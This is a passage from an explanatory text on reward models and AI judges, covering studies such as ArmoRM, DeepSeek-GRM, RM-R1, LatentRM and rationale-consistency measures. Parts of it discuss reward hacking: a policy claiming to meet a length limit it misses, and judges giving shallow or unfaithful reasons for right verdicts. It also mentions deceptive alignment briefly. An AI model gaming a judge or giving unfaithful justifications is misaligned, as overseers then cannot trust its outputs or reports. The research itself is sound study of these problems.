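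These counts exaggerate the contrast. Two of the heads that failed on HH-RLHF were right about 60% of the time, which is well above chance for 800 pairs. On HelpSteer2, four of the five heads with published accuracies scored below 65%, so the audit must have applied a looser standard there. The audit also names some heads, such as "engagement" and "depth", that are not on the official list, so its findings about them are unreliable.

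The official list does include verbosity, and how accurate that head appears depends heavily on the test data. It gave the preferred response the higher score in only 39% of HH-RLHF pairs, but it identified the wordier response in 95% of HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ mainly in verbosity. A head can measure wordiness well even if wordiness is a poor guide to what people choose. To check that a head measures the quality it is named for, an auditor needs pairs that differ in that quality and little else.

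ArmoRM can break any single score into separate attributes, but the heads that score them overlap. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 across responses. In pairs selected to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, and four other heads did better. Its output may therefore be closer to a measure of overall quality. Each attribute score is also a number that needs an explanation.

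### Explaining one verdict

When a scalar reward model ranks one written answer below another, the scores do not show what made the difference or what change would have reversed the ranking. Researchers can investigate by editing the answer and scoring it again. Because a scalar model's scores are repeatable, any change in the score comes from the edit.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used GPT-4o to edit responses one attribute at a time, from a list of 15 that included harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. GPT-4o picked out the words relevant to the attribute and rewrote the text around them to make the winning response worse or the losing one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's ranking is called a counterfactual, while one that leaves the ranking in place is called a semifactual and suggests that the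 attribute mattered less.

In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks who owns a phone number. Two reward models both preferred the response that kept the information private, so an accuracy test would have counted both as correct. Edits to several attributes, including assertiveness and relevance, reversed the first model's ranking, and the researchers concluded that its preference reflected manner and helpfulness without accounting for the privacy problem. Only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's ranking.

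In another example, about betting on dog fights, the reward model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question, but adding disrespectful language or false information to that response raised its score. The team found similar faults in two larger models with 8 billion parameters.

Editing many pairs also reveals general tendencies. For each attribute, the team counted how often an edit reversed the ranking. On pairs about harmful requests, one of three models was notably more sensitive to harm than the others, and it was the only one trained on that dataset. This is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew in advance which model should stand out.

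The method does not always produce an explanation. Jiang and colleagues could reverse the ranking both by worsening the winner and by improving the loser in 69% of pairs about harmful requests and 80% of pairs about helpfulness. In a third dataset, with much longer responses, they could do so in only 33%. The student's essay would probably be among the harder cases. The method also relies on a fixed list of attributes, which may not include the real reason.

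He, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the list in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to read two responses, knowing which scored higher, and write down specific behaviours that might explain the difference. They then tested each reason in two ways. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. They trained the model further using reasons that passed both tests as good examples and those that failed as bad ones.

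After this training, between 38% and 48% of the reasons passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model it was explaining. The figure was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without the training, and 19% to 23% for Jiang and colleagues' method. Some failures may come from the edits, since it is hard to rewrite a passage and change only one thing. Still, a reason given to a student would more likely than not fail at least one test. She could ask for the tests to be run on her own answer, which would require two rewrites and two new scores.

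Researchers can also flag doubtful scores without explaining them. Wang, Huo and colleagues compared a response's hidden state with clusters of hidden states from responses that people had rated for MRMBench's six qualities. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the harmlessness clusters. Closeness shows resemblance, not cause, but the score deserves less trust when a response is far from every cluster. When the team ignored the rewards for such responses during training, the policy's win rate rose from about 57% to 62.5%. Ignoring the same number of rewards at random lowered it to 54.3%.

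The reasons in He and colleagues' study were also more useful to developers when taken together. The team collected those that had little to do with quality and added the behaviours they described to responses that people had rejected. It then trained the reward model to keep scoring these responses below the better ones. This made the model more robust on tests of reward hacking and largely preserved its general accuracy.

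## The case for written judgements

A generative judge writes its reasons before it gives a verdict, whereas people have to work out the reasons for a scalar reward model's score afterwards, using edits, probes and other tools. Supporters argue that writing the reasons first makes the verdict easier to check and also more accurate, because language models often solve problems in writing that they get wrong when they answer immediately. Developers can also change the criteria by editing the judge's instructions, and can use more computation on a difficult case by running the judge again.

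### Written checks of mathematics

A generative judge can calculate an intermediate result, write it down and use it in the next step, which a scalar model can't do because it makes only one pass over a solution. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much writing out the steps helps by training small language models to check mathematical solutions this way.

Their main training set came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, and the team kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. Gemini then wrote several step-by-step checks of each solution, using another solution that reached the right answer to help it find errors. The team discarded checks that ended in the wrong verdict, and dropped all of a solution's checks unless more than half agreed with the answer key. They then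 trained smaller Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, to write such checks without seeing the second solution.

The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 checks. Any single check may contain a mistake, but all 32 are less likely to contain the same one.

In the streaming-subscription example, the written check rejects the $8 price for the bundle and corrects the later steps, so that the total cost is $26 instead of $18 and the customer saves $34 instead of $42. A reader can confirm each of these figures.

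To isolate the effect of writing, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. It performed about as well as the scalar model or slightly better. Adding the written check improved the results substantially, so most of the benefit came from the check rather than from replacing a number with a word. Training also mattered. Gemini 1.0 Pro was more capable than the Gemma models, but when the team only prompted it to check solutions, it did worse than the trained Gemma models, even with 32 votes.

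In the most quoted result, the share of GSM8K test problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among 16 solutions. The 73% is evidently Gemini's score with one solution and no verifier, so the increase doesn't measure the verifier's advantage over a scalar model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on mathematics questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and published the scalar model's results on those questions as well.

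| Subject | No verifier | Scalar verifier | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from having a trained verifier of either kind. Written checks added 0.5 to 3.5 points. The gains were larger on the harder subjects, even though the verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

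On competition problems, the verifier with written checks needed 5 candidate solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But it checked each solution 32 times, so it wrote 160 checks, while the scalar verifier made 32 quick passes. The method therefore uses less computation to write solutions but far more to judge them.

Mathematics also suits this method unusually well because its answers can be checked. The answer key was used to label the solutions, give Gemini the correct one, and filter out bad checks. There is no answer key for a letter of condolence or a summary of a news story.

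### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

Without an answer key, a judge needs criteria for a good response. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes principles for each request. When a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors, it weighted the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the course at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It then compared two responses on these criteria and scored them 8 and 9, in line with the human label. A scalar model trained on the same base gave the other response the higher score.

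The team evaluated the judge on RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE, one with crowdsourced preferences and the other with questions that have verifiable answers. Average accuracy was 69.9% with principles and 67.5% without them. Sampling several judgements and adding up their scores raised accuracy further.

| Judgements combined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, always choosing the likeliest next token | 69.9% |
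| One, randomly sampled | 67.9% |
| 8, randomly sampled | 70.6% |
| 32, randomly sampled | 71.0% |
| Best 4 of 8 | 72.0% |
| Best 16 of 32 | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues compare 32 votes with a single randomly sampled judgement and find a gain of 3.1 points. But a developer who wanted only one judgement would use the most likely text, and 32 votes improve on that by just 1.1 points. The larger gains in the last two rows depend on a scalar reward model that estimates whether each judgement is right, so that the team can discard the worse half. DeepSeek-GRM's best result therefore combines the two designs.

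For comparison, the scalar model averaged 68.6% and GPT-4o 71.3%. Repeated sampling can also substitute for a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, while one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. However, the larger version had less training as a judge because the team lacked the resources to put it through reinforcement learning.

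One of the team's examples shows how voting corrects an error. Two programs compute a number sequence in which some terms depend on the next term as well as the two before. The first program adds an extra quantity and gives 11 where the answer should be 8, while the second is correct. In its first judgement, DeepSeek-GRM wrongly found a mistake in both programs and scored each 8. In two further judgements, with the programs in the opposite order, it found the real error and scored the faulty program 5 and 7 and the correct one 9 and 10. The correct program therefore won by 27 points to 20. The filtering model had also given the first judgement by far the lowest rating.

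Reinforcement learning also made the judge's written judgements much longer on reasoning tasks and slightly shorter on safety questions, while their length barely changed on ordinary chat. This is some evidence that a judge can learn to write more where it helps. But more writing is not always better. On a sample of 300 RewardBench pairs, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, scored 95.6% on the reasoning pairs but 84.9% overall, below DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0% on the full benchmark.

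The results are less favourable on verifiable questions, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% and the scalar model 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that writing helps on questions of this kind. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model picks up hidden features of correct reasoning, whereas a judge that writes must reason well enough to examine the answer. A weak reasoner may write down a mistaken analysis. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training on checks filtered for mathematics.

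### Criteria in plain words

To add a criterion to a scalar reward model, a developer usually has to collect new preference pairs and retrain the model. With a generative judge, she can write the criterion into the instructions. This helps only if the judge applies the criterion correctly, which Liu and colleagues tested on RewardBench's difficult chat questions.

An ordinary Gemma model chose the better response 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with a selected set written by GPT-4o. The last figure is optimistic because the team selected principles that had led to the right verdict on the same questions. A fairer test gave GPT-4o principles written by DeepSeek-GRM, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1%. Principles that GPT-4o had written for itself made almost no difference. One model's principles can therefore improve another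 model's judgements without any training, but the gain was small and depended on which model wrote them.

Developers can also supply facts in a generative model's instructions. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE's verifiable questions rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when its instructions included the correct answer. The model then mostly had to compare responses with that answer, but developers can't give a standard scalar model the same help because it has no instructions.

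Wu points out in his survey that a critique can also suggest how to improve a response, as well as explain its score. A policy can learn from a scalar reward that a solution to the streaming problem is bad, but the written check also shows how to fix it, by pricing both services before applying the discount.

### Errors that people can find

Written judgements help developers investigate a judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues read ten wrong judgements from each benchmark and sorted them by cause. In most cases the principles were sound but the judge applied them incorrectly, because the response was too complex or judging it required counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge. Some verdicts were wrong because of how the principles were weighted. In a few cases, the person reading the judgement disagreed with the benchmark's label rather than the verdict.

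These causes need different remedies, such as a calculator, a search engine or better labels. A scalar model would have given the team only a list of wrong scores.

In one of the failures, a user complained that a chatbot's "real-time" cryptocurrency prices were wrong. One response admitted that it had no access to live data and explained where to find it. The other apologised and gave a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM scored the honest response 7 and the other 5, but the human label favoured the new prices. The critique praised those prices for their accuracy, which the judge had no way to check. The critique lets a reader see this flaw in the judgement and gives them reason to question the label, which the scores alone would not do.

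### Scoring a response with its critique

Some designs keep the written critique but use a scalar model to produce the score. The simplest version takes the critique from another model. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each response, attached it to the response and trained a scalar model on the combined text. Each new response also needs a critique before it can be scored, so this design loses much of the compute that a scalar model usually saves.

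The gains were large when the critiques were good and the reward model was weak. Adding critiques from GPT-4 Turbo to 5,000 preference pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0% for a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, and from 71.8% to 85.3% for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model. For the larger model, 5,000 pairs with these critiques gave better overall results than 200,000 pairs without them, which is the basis for the claim that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs.

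That ratio depends heavily on which model writes the critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model than GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18 to one. The overall advantage had almost disappeared when the reward models with and without critiques were each trained on 200,000 pairs. Critiques from a small Llama chat model lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's reasoning accuracy to 43.1%. Even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques slightly lowered reasoning accuracy, from 90.3% to 87.1%, for a model that already had extensive preference training, though they still helped that model with trick questions.

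Some of the improvement may be the critic's own judgement passed on to the scalar model. Ye and colleagues argue against this because the critic Command R+ did much worse when they asked it to score the responses directly. However, it got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They counted a pair as correct only if the preferred response scored higher, so many of the failures were probably ties on the 11-point scale, and the critic's judgement may have been better than its whole-number scores could show.

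Later designs train the reward model to write the critique itself. *Critique-out-Loud* (CLoud, 2024) trains it to imitate critiques from a stronger model. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers images as well as text, uses critiques based on human annotations. Its model has one output layer for the critique and another for the score, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. The scoring layer uses the annotation-based critiques during training, but after training it uses the model's own, which may be worse.

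When Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud on the same Gemma model as DeepSeek-GRM, it averaged 68.7%, almost the same as the plain scalar model's 68.6%. Averaging the scores from eight sampled critiques, instead of using one, added only 0.3 points. The critiques varied a great deal between runs but the scores hardly changed, so the scoring model had apparently learned to give little weight to the differences.

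### LatentRM: training the text and the score together

In the earlier designs, the model that writes critiques learns to imitate good ones, whether or not they help the scalar model. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentRM, which instead rewards critiques that lead the scalar model to rank responses as humans did.

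The writer first produces a rubric, an evaluation of each response and a written score. A separate scalar model reads all this and computes its own score for each response from the hidden state just before the written score appears. Training maximises

E[ log P(human ranking | prompt, responses, critique) ],

where E is the average over critiques the writer might produce. For two responses, P is the Bradley-Terry probability. For longer lists, it is an extension called the Plackett-Luce model.

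The writer produces eight critiques for each case. In a simplified example with only two, the scalar model reads the first critique and puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, which gives the human choice a probability of 0.88 and a log probability of −0.13. After the second critique, the gap is 0.5, the probability 0.62 and the log probability −0.47. The average log probability is −0.30, so training makes the first critique more likely because it scored above the average, and the second less likely because it scored below. Outcome-only training would treat the two as equally good if both ended in the right verdict. The scalar model trains on the same critiques at the same time, so it learns from the kind of text it will read in use.

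Lee and colleagues compared several designs built on the same model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using about 43,000 training examples. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench as a whole, on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, and on PPE's verifiable questions.

| Design | RM-Bench | Hardest comparisons | PPE, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 75.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Generative judge, before training | 77.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
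| Generative judge, after training | 81.3% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Critique and score, separate objectives | 81.7% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

The scalar model improves most when it can read a critique. Training the two parts towards a single goal adds 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. The untrained judge scores 67.2% on PPE, well above DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%, which suggests that much of DeepSeek-GRM's trouble with verifiable questions came from its older base model.

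The team also trained a policy with each reward model and had another language model compare the policies' responses, correcting for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, 52.0% against the version with separate objectives and 51.5% against the generative judge. With about 1,000 comparisons each and a single training run per design, the last two margins could easily be due to chance. LatentRM also did worse than the scalar model on the safety cases in the team's test set. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because general and mathematical examples made up 70% of the training data.

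### What a readable critique leaves open

A critique can be easy to read and still be shallow or wrong. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. The written check identifies this error and gives the right figure, 20%. But it also rejects the correct addition, falsely claiming that the solution did not convert 90 minutes to 1.5 hours. Because the final "No" is right, a filter based only on verdicts would accept the check despite this mistake. DeepSeek-GRM's verdict on the neuroscience reviews is also right, but its critique praises the creativity of the winning metaphors without discussing any of them.

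Critics also question whether the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they produced the verdict. A model can write a plausible justification for a choice it made on other grounds, such as length. LatentRM's final score can also contradict its text. When the written scores ranked the responses wrongly, the scalar model often ranked them correctly. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scalar model uses the evidence in the critique instead of copying its conclusion. But in those cases, a person who read only the critique would be wrong about which response the policy was learning to imitate.

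## Why free-form judgements dwell on surface faults

A written judgement is more useful than a score only if it identifies the faults that matter. In 2025, *RM-R1*, which introduced the RM-R1 family of reasoning reward models, called the reasoning of earlier generative judges "often superficial and unhelpful for reliable judgment" and gave two examples. In 2026, two research teams at Alibaba measured the problem by comparing the reasons that judges write with the reasons that people give.

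### A harmful reply and a tidy list

In the opening example of *RM-R1*, a user keeps making mistakes at work, feels inadequate and asks whether to quit. One response says that mistakes are often part of learning and suggests talking to a mentor or supervisor. The other says that the job may not be right for someone who keeps "messing up". A language model with no special training as a judge chose the second response. The RM-R1 judge wrote a rubric that included empathy and psychological safety, wrote that the second response might reinforce the user's negative beliefs, and chose the first.

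RM-R1's developers say the off-the-shelf model failed to evaluate the emotional harm because it had overfitted to patterns in its training data. But the only output they show from that model is its verdict, "Second message", without a critique. The example shows that the judge chose a harmful response, but not which features of the responses led to that choice.

The second example includes critiques. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Response A is a bare numbered list of 11 symptoms. Response B describes the disease, explains seven symptoms and recommends consulting a healthcare provider. The developers compared two judges based on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained only with reinforcement learning. The other, the full RM-R1, was trained to imitate critiques from stronger models before reinforcement learning. Each judge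 wrote a weighted rubric before its verdict.

| Criterion | Reinforcement learning alone | Full RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 40% | none |
| Accuracy | none | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 30% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | none | 10% |
| Verdict | A | B |

The first judge's rubric left out accuracy. The judge's critique described A as comprehensive, clear and organised, and B's explanation of the disease as possibly unnecessary. RM-R1 chose B, which matched the label, and wrote that two of the symptoms A listed, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", were not typical of the disease.

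That objection is only partly right. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, because misshapen red blood cells can block vessels in the retina. A also omits the attacks of pain that are the disease's best-known symptom, a more serious fault that neither judge identified. RM-R1 used a better criterion than the other judge and reached the right verdict, but its reason was partly mistaken.

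RM-R1's developers picked both examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. Accuracy tests do not show this either. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on RewardBench after reinforcement learning alone with the same kind of instructions, compared with 91.4% for the full RM-R1. If these two larger judges differed as much in their reasoning as the smaller ones did in this example, the scores would barely show it.

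### Why outcome-only training rewards weak reasons

A judge comparing two responses has only two possible verdicts, so it can be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this makes outcome-only training unreliable, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct verdict based on careful analysis.

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60 of 100 pairs and gets all of them right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Its accuracy is 80%, but a quarter of its right verdicts have no sound reason behind them. For any judge that either reasons soundly or guesses, with overall accuracy a, the share of right verdicts that are guesses is

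(1 − a) / a.

At 90% accuracy, this is 11%. At 65%, it is 54%, so most of the rewarded critiques would be unsound.

A guess is less likely to be right when there are more possible answers. The table assumes the same judge still reasons soundly on 60% of cases but guesses among more options on the rest.

| Possible answers | Accuracy | Share of right answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
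| 4 | 70% | 14% |
| 100 | 60.4% | 0.7% |

Mathematics problems often have so many possible answers that a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Lucky guesses are harder to avoid when training judges, because preference datasets mostly contain pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* holds that judges cannot avoid them because comparing two responses is the task itself, but that is slightly too strong. OpenAI's labelers ranked at least four responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, and a judge that had to pick the best of four would guess right only a quarter of the time.

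Judges may come to focus on surface faults because surface features such as length can predict a noisy label much better than chance, while a careful critique can contradict it. Guessing alone does not explain this focus, because sound reasoning should still earn more reward than guessing over many pairs.

Suppose careful checking agrees with the label on 75% of pairs, while choosing the longer and tidier response agrees on 70%. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with the label and 0 otherwise, checking earns only 0.05 more on average. Each strategy would need about 160 attempts for that advantage to be as large as the typical random variation in the difference between their average rewards.

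Some datasets contain much stronger shortcuts. *RM-R1* reports one in a set of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. In roughly 30% of the data, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. These rejected responses also tended to be multi-turn conversations, while the preferred ones were single replies. A judge could have picked the winner in these pairs without reading the content, so the researchers removed them. Most of the affected pairs were about mathematics and code, where one would expect the label to depend on correctness.

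### How often right verdicts have flawed critiques

To find out how often judges are right for poor reasons, researchers need examples in which people explain their choices. HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset, includes written human critiques as well as preference labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a simple program to check a judge's verdict against the HelpSteer3 label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check how closely the judge's critique resembles the human one.

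The researchers describe two kinds of flawed critique, one of which is factually wrong. In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and prefers the first because it is better structured. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

Other critiques are true but trivial. In one example, a user asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job, and the judge's critique of one response is that "I'm so sorry to hear" could sound too somber. The judge picks a more upbeat message, which the human critic faults for dismissing the friend's feelings by telling him not to stress too much. The researchers present this as a right verdict with a poor reason, but the human critic's objection suggests the verdict is wrong too.

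The main results cover only the pairs on which the judge's verdict was right.

| Judge | Share of right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44.24% |

Each figure is the share of right verdicts that came with a flawed critique, or P(flawed critique | right verdict). The share of all critiques that were flawed was higher, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques too. The researchers summarise their findings by saying that 20% to 30% of right verdicts had flawed critiques, although the figure was above 30% for two of these three judges.

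Guessing could explain many of the right verdicts that came with flawed critiques. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was about 82% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 80%. If each judge either reasons soundly or guesses, the formula above gives flawed critiques for 22% of Gemini's right verdicts and 24% of Claude's. The measured rates are higher, especially for Claude. The difference may come from shortcuts that work better than guessing, or from sound critiques that were counted as flawed because they did not resemble the human ones.

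As a control, the team tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gemini compared each solution with a reference solution and checked the answer and the reasoning. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model, as expected from the guessing argument.

The mathematics test may also have been more lenient, because a model could pass with any valid reasoning, however unusual, while a judge could fail for making a valid criticism that differed from the human critic's. Some of the gap between mathematics and judging may therefore come from how the team measured them.

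### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, counted how many of the human critic's specific reasons the judge also gave, rather than classifying the whole critique as sound or flawed. They call this measure rationale consistency.

The team sampled 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 divided each human critique into separate reasons, dropping repetition and general statements of opinion. The team kept examples with three to seven reasons. It inspected 93 cases by hand and found that the lists of reasons faithfully represented the original critiques.

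Each judge then listed its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Another language model compared this list with the human reasons and scored each possible match from 0 to 1. A vague reason scored 0 even if it was broadly correct. Each of the judge's reasons could count towards only one human reason, so one broad complaint could not match several specific ones.

For N examples, the measure is

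rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ Sₖ / nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of human reasons in example k, and Sₖ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching between the two lists. A judge that fully matches two of four human reasons scores 0.5 on that example.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human critic preferred response B and gave four reasons, one of which counted against B. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini also preferred B.

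| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for advertisements | missed | missed |
| A's advertisements exceed 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |

Both models would score full marks on an accuracy test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was 0 and o3's was 0.75. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and the clear label on each option, among other things. It also credited B for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, apparently without counting the characters in either response. A policy could exploit this by claiming to meet a limit that its response does not meet.

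Wang and colleagues tested 19 leading language models from the previous year. Models with higher accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency, matching roughly two in five of the human reasons.

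### How training changes the reasons

Comparing finished models does not show whether outcome-only training makes critiques worse, because a weak critique could reflect a weak model. Wang and colleagues therefore measured a judge's rationale consistency before and after outcome-only training on HelpSteer3. It fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the HelpSteer3 examples, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative-writing examples.

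The judge could still pick the preferred response. During training, it earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts as a second judge that the team also rewarded for giving the reasons humans gave. But by the end, the first judge's critiques scored about 24% lower on a measure of how well their reasons matched the human ones.

The team also used DeepSeek-R1 to label individual reasons with seven types of flaw, including comments only on style, claims that nobody could check, and praise for one response without comparing it with the other. One-sided praise rose from 17.76% of reasons before outcome-only training to 61.97% afterwards. Style-only comments and uncheckable claims also became more common. Most reasons before training cited something specific in a response, such as the location of an error, but afterwards more were general remarks, such as that one response was "more detailed".

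Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often chose a winner first and then praised it. We cannot tell from the labels whether the judge decided before it explained, so we don't know whether its critiques give the real reasons for its verdicts. But we would expect the shift towards general praise if checking the evidence does little to increase the reward.

The word counts in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* support the same conclusion. A judge trained only on outcomes used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for a judge that also learned from human critiques. The first judge used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging" more often, while the second more often used words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". This comparison is weaker evidence than the before-and-after test because the second judge earned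 rewards for resembling human critics. Its richer vocabulary therefore does not show that outcome-only training made the first judge's vocabulary poorer.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The experiments provide no evidence of such a plan. The judge gave weaker reasons when the reward did not depend on them, and a preference for shortcuts is enough to explain that.

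### How reliable the measures are

All these measurements use human critiques as the standard, but human critiques are incomplete and sometimes debatable. In the advertisement example, the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying whether this meant characters or words, and the human critic assumed characters. If the user meant words, response A was well within the limit, and one of the four human reasons was wrong. The critic of the French Revolution answers had a fair point about emphasis, but many historians count the king's weak leadership among the causes.

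A judge may also notice a valid fault that the human critic missed, but rationale consistency gives no credit for this. A score of 0.4 means that the judge failed to mention about 60% of the human reasons, not that 60% of its own reasons were false. Wang and colleagues also generally limited each model to five reasons, so even a perfect judge could score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on an example with seven human reasons.

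The other team's measure can be harsh for a different reason. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match human ones with the share of human points that the judge found. Suppose a human critic makes three main points and a judge makes five, two of which match. The two shares are 0.4 and 0.67, and the F1 score is 0.5. When the team used this measure in training, a critique had to score above 0.5 to count as sound. The judge's critique in this example would fail despite including most of the human points, even if its three other points were valid.

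When the team rewarded a judge only for the share of human points it found, with no penalty for extra points, the judge learned to produce too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse.

A language model also has to identify when two differently worded reasons mean the same thing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests this step on 49 critiques that researchers labelled correct or incorrect by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 45 of the labels when it compared the main points of the judge's critique with those of a human critique. It matched only 36 when it assessed the judge's critique directly, without a human critique for comparison. GPT-4o-mini matched 13 in the direct test.

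Comparison with a human critique is therefore much easier than direct assessment, but 49 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Agreement in 45 of the 49 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 80% to 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also both the grader and one of the judges in the main test, where it had the lowest rate of flawed critiques among the three judges with published figures. It may have graded critiques in its own style more leniently.

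Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which model did the matching. Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical rationale consistency scores, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set of scores perfectly predicted the other. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect the peculiarities of one model, but both models could still make the same mistake where people would not.

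The ranking of models was also similar to the one on HelpSteer3 when different people annotated creative writing. Three annotators gave reasons for each of 350 examples, and the team dropped those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. The rank correlation with HelpSteer3 was 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved into first place.

The dropped examples made up 41% of the original set, so people often disagreed about creative writing too. This makes the ceiling of 0.4 hard to interpret. A model with a score of 0.4 would be close to human performance if two careful people matched only half of each other's reasons, but far behind if they matched 90%. The team's main results do not include a comparison between people.

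The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores because every judge was scored against the same incomplete human lists, with the same imperfect matching. These limitations cannot easily explain why o3 did so much better than o3-mini. They could explain the decline after outcome-only training only if training had led the judge to find more valid faults that people had missed, and the increase in one-sided praise suggests otherwise.

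### Missed harm

RM-R1's example of the discouraged worker raises the more specific concern that a judge might comment on minor qualities and overlook the harm a response could do. Neither study of human reasons measures this separately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* distinguishes main points from trivial ones, but a main point may concern a factual error or an ignored instruction rather than a danger to the user. Wang and colleagues' seven types of flaw don't include failing to notice harm.

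Rationale consistency also gives every human reason the same weight, so a judge can score well while missing the most serious fault. Suppose a human critic lists a dangerous drug dose, a spelling mistake, a missing heading and an awkward sentence. A judge that finds everything except the dose scores 0.75, while one that finds only the dose scores 0.25.

Standard safety tests cover harm, but they grade only the judge's verdict. On RewardBench's safety questions, the 32-billion-parameter judge in *RM-R1* improved from 86.8% before training to 91.6% after reinforcement learning alone, close to the full RM-R1's 91.9%. So outcome-only training did not make the judge worse at choosing the safer response, but these scores don't measure whether its critiques identified the danger.

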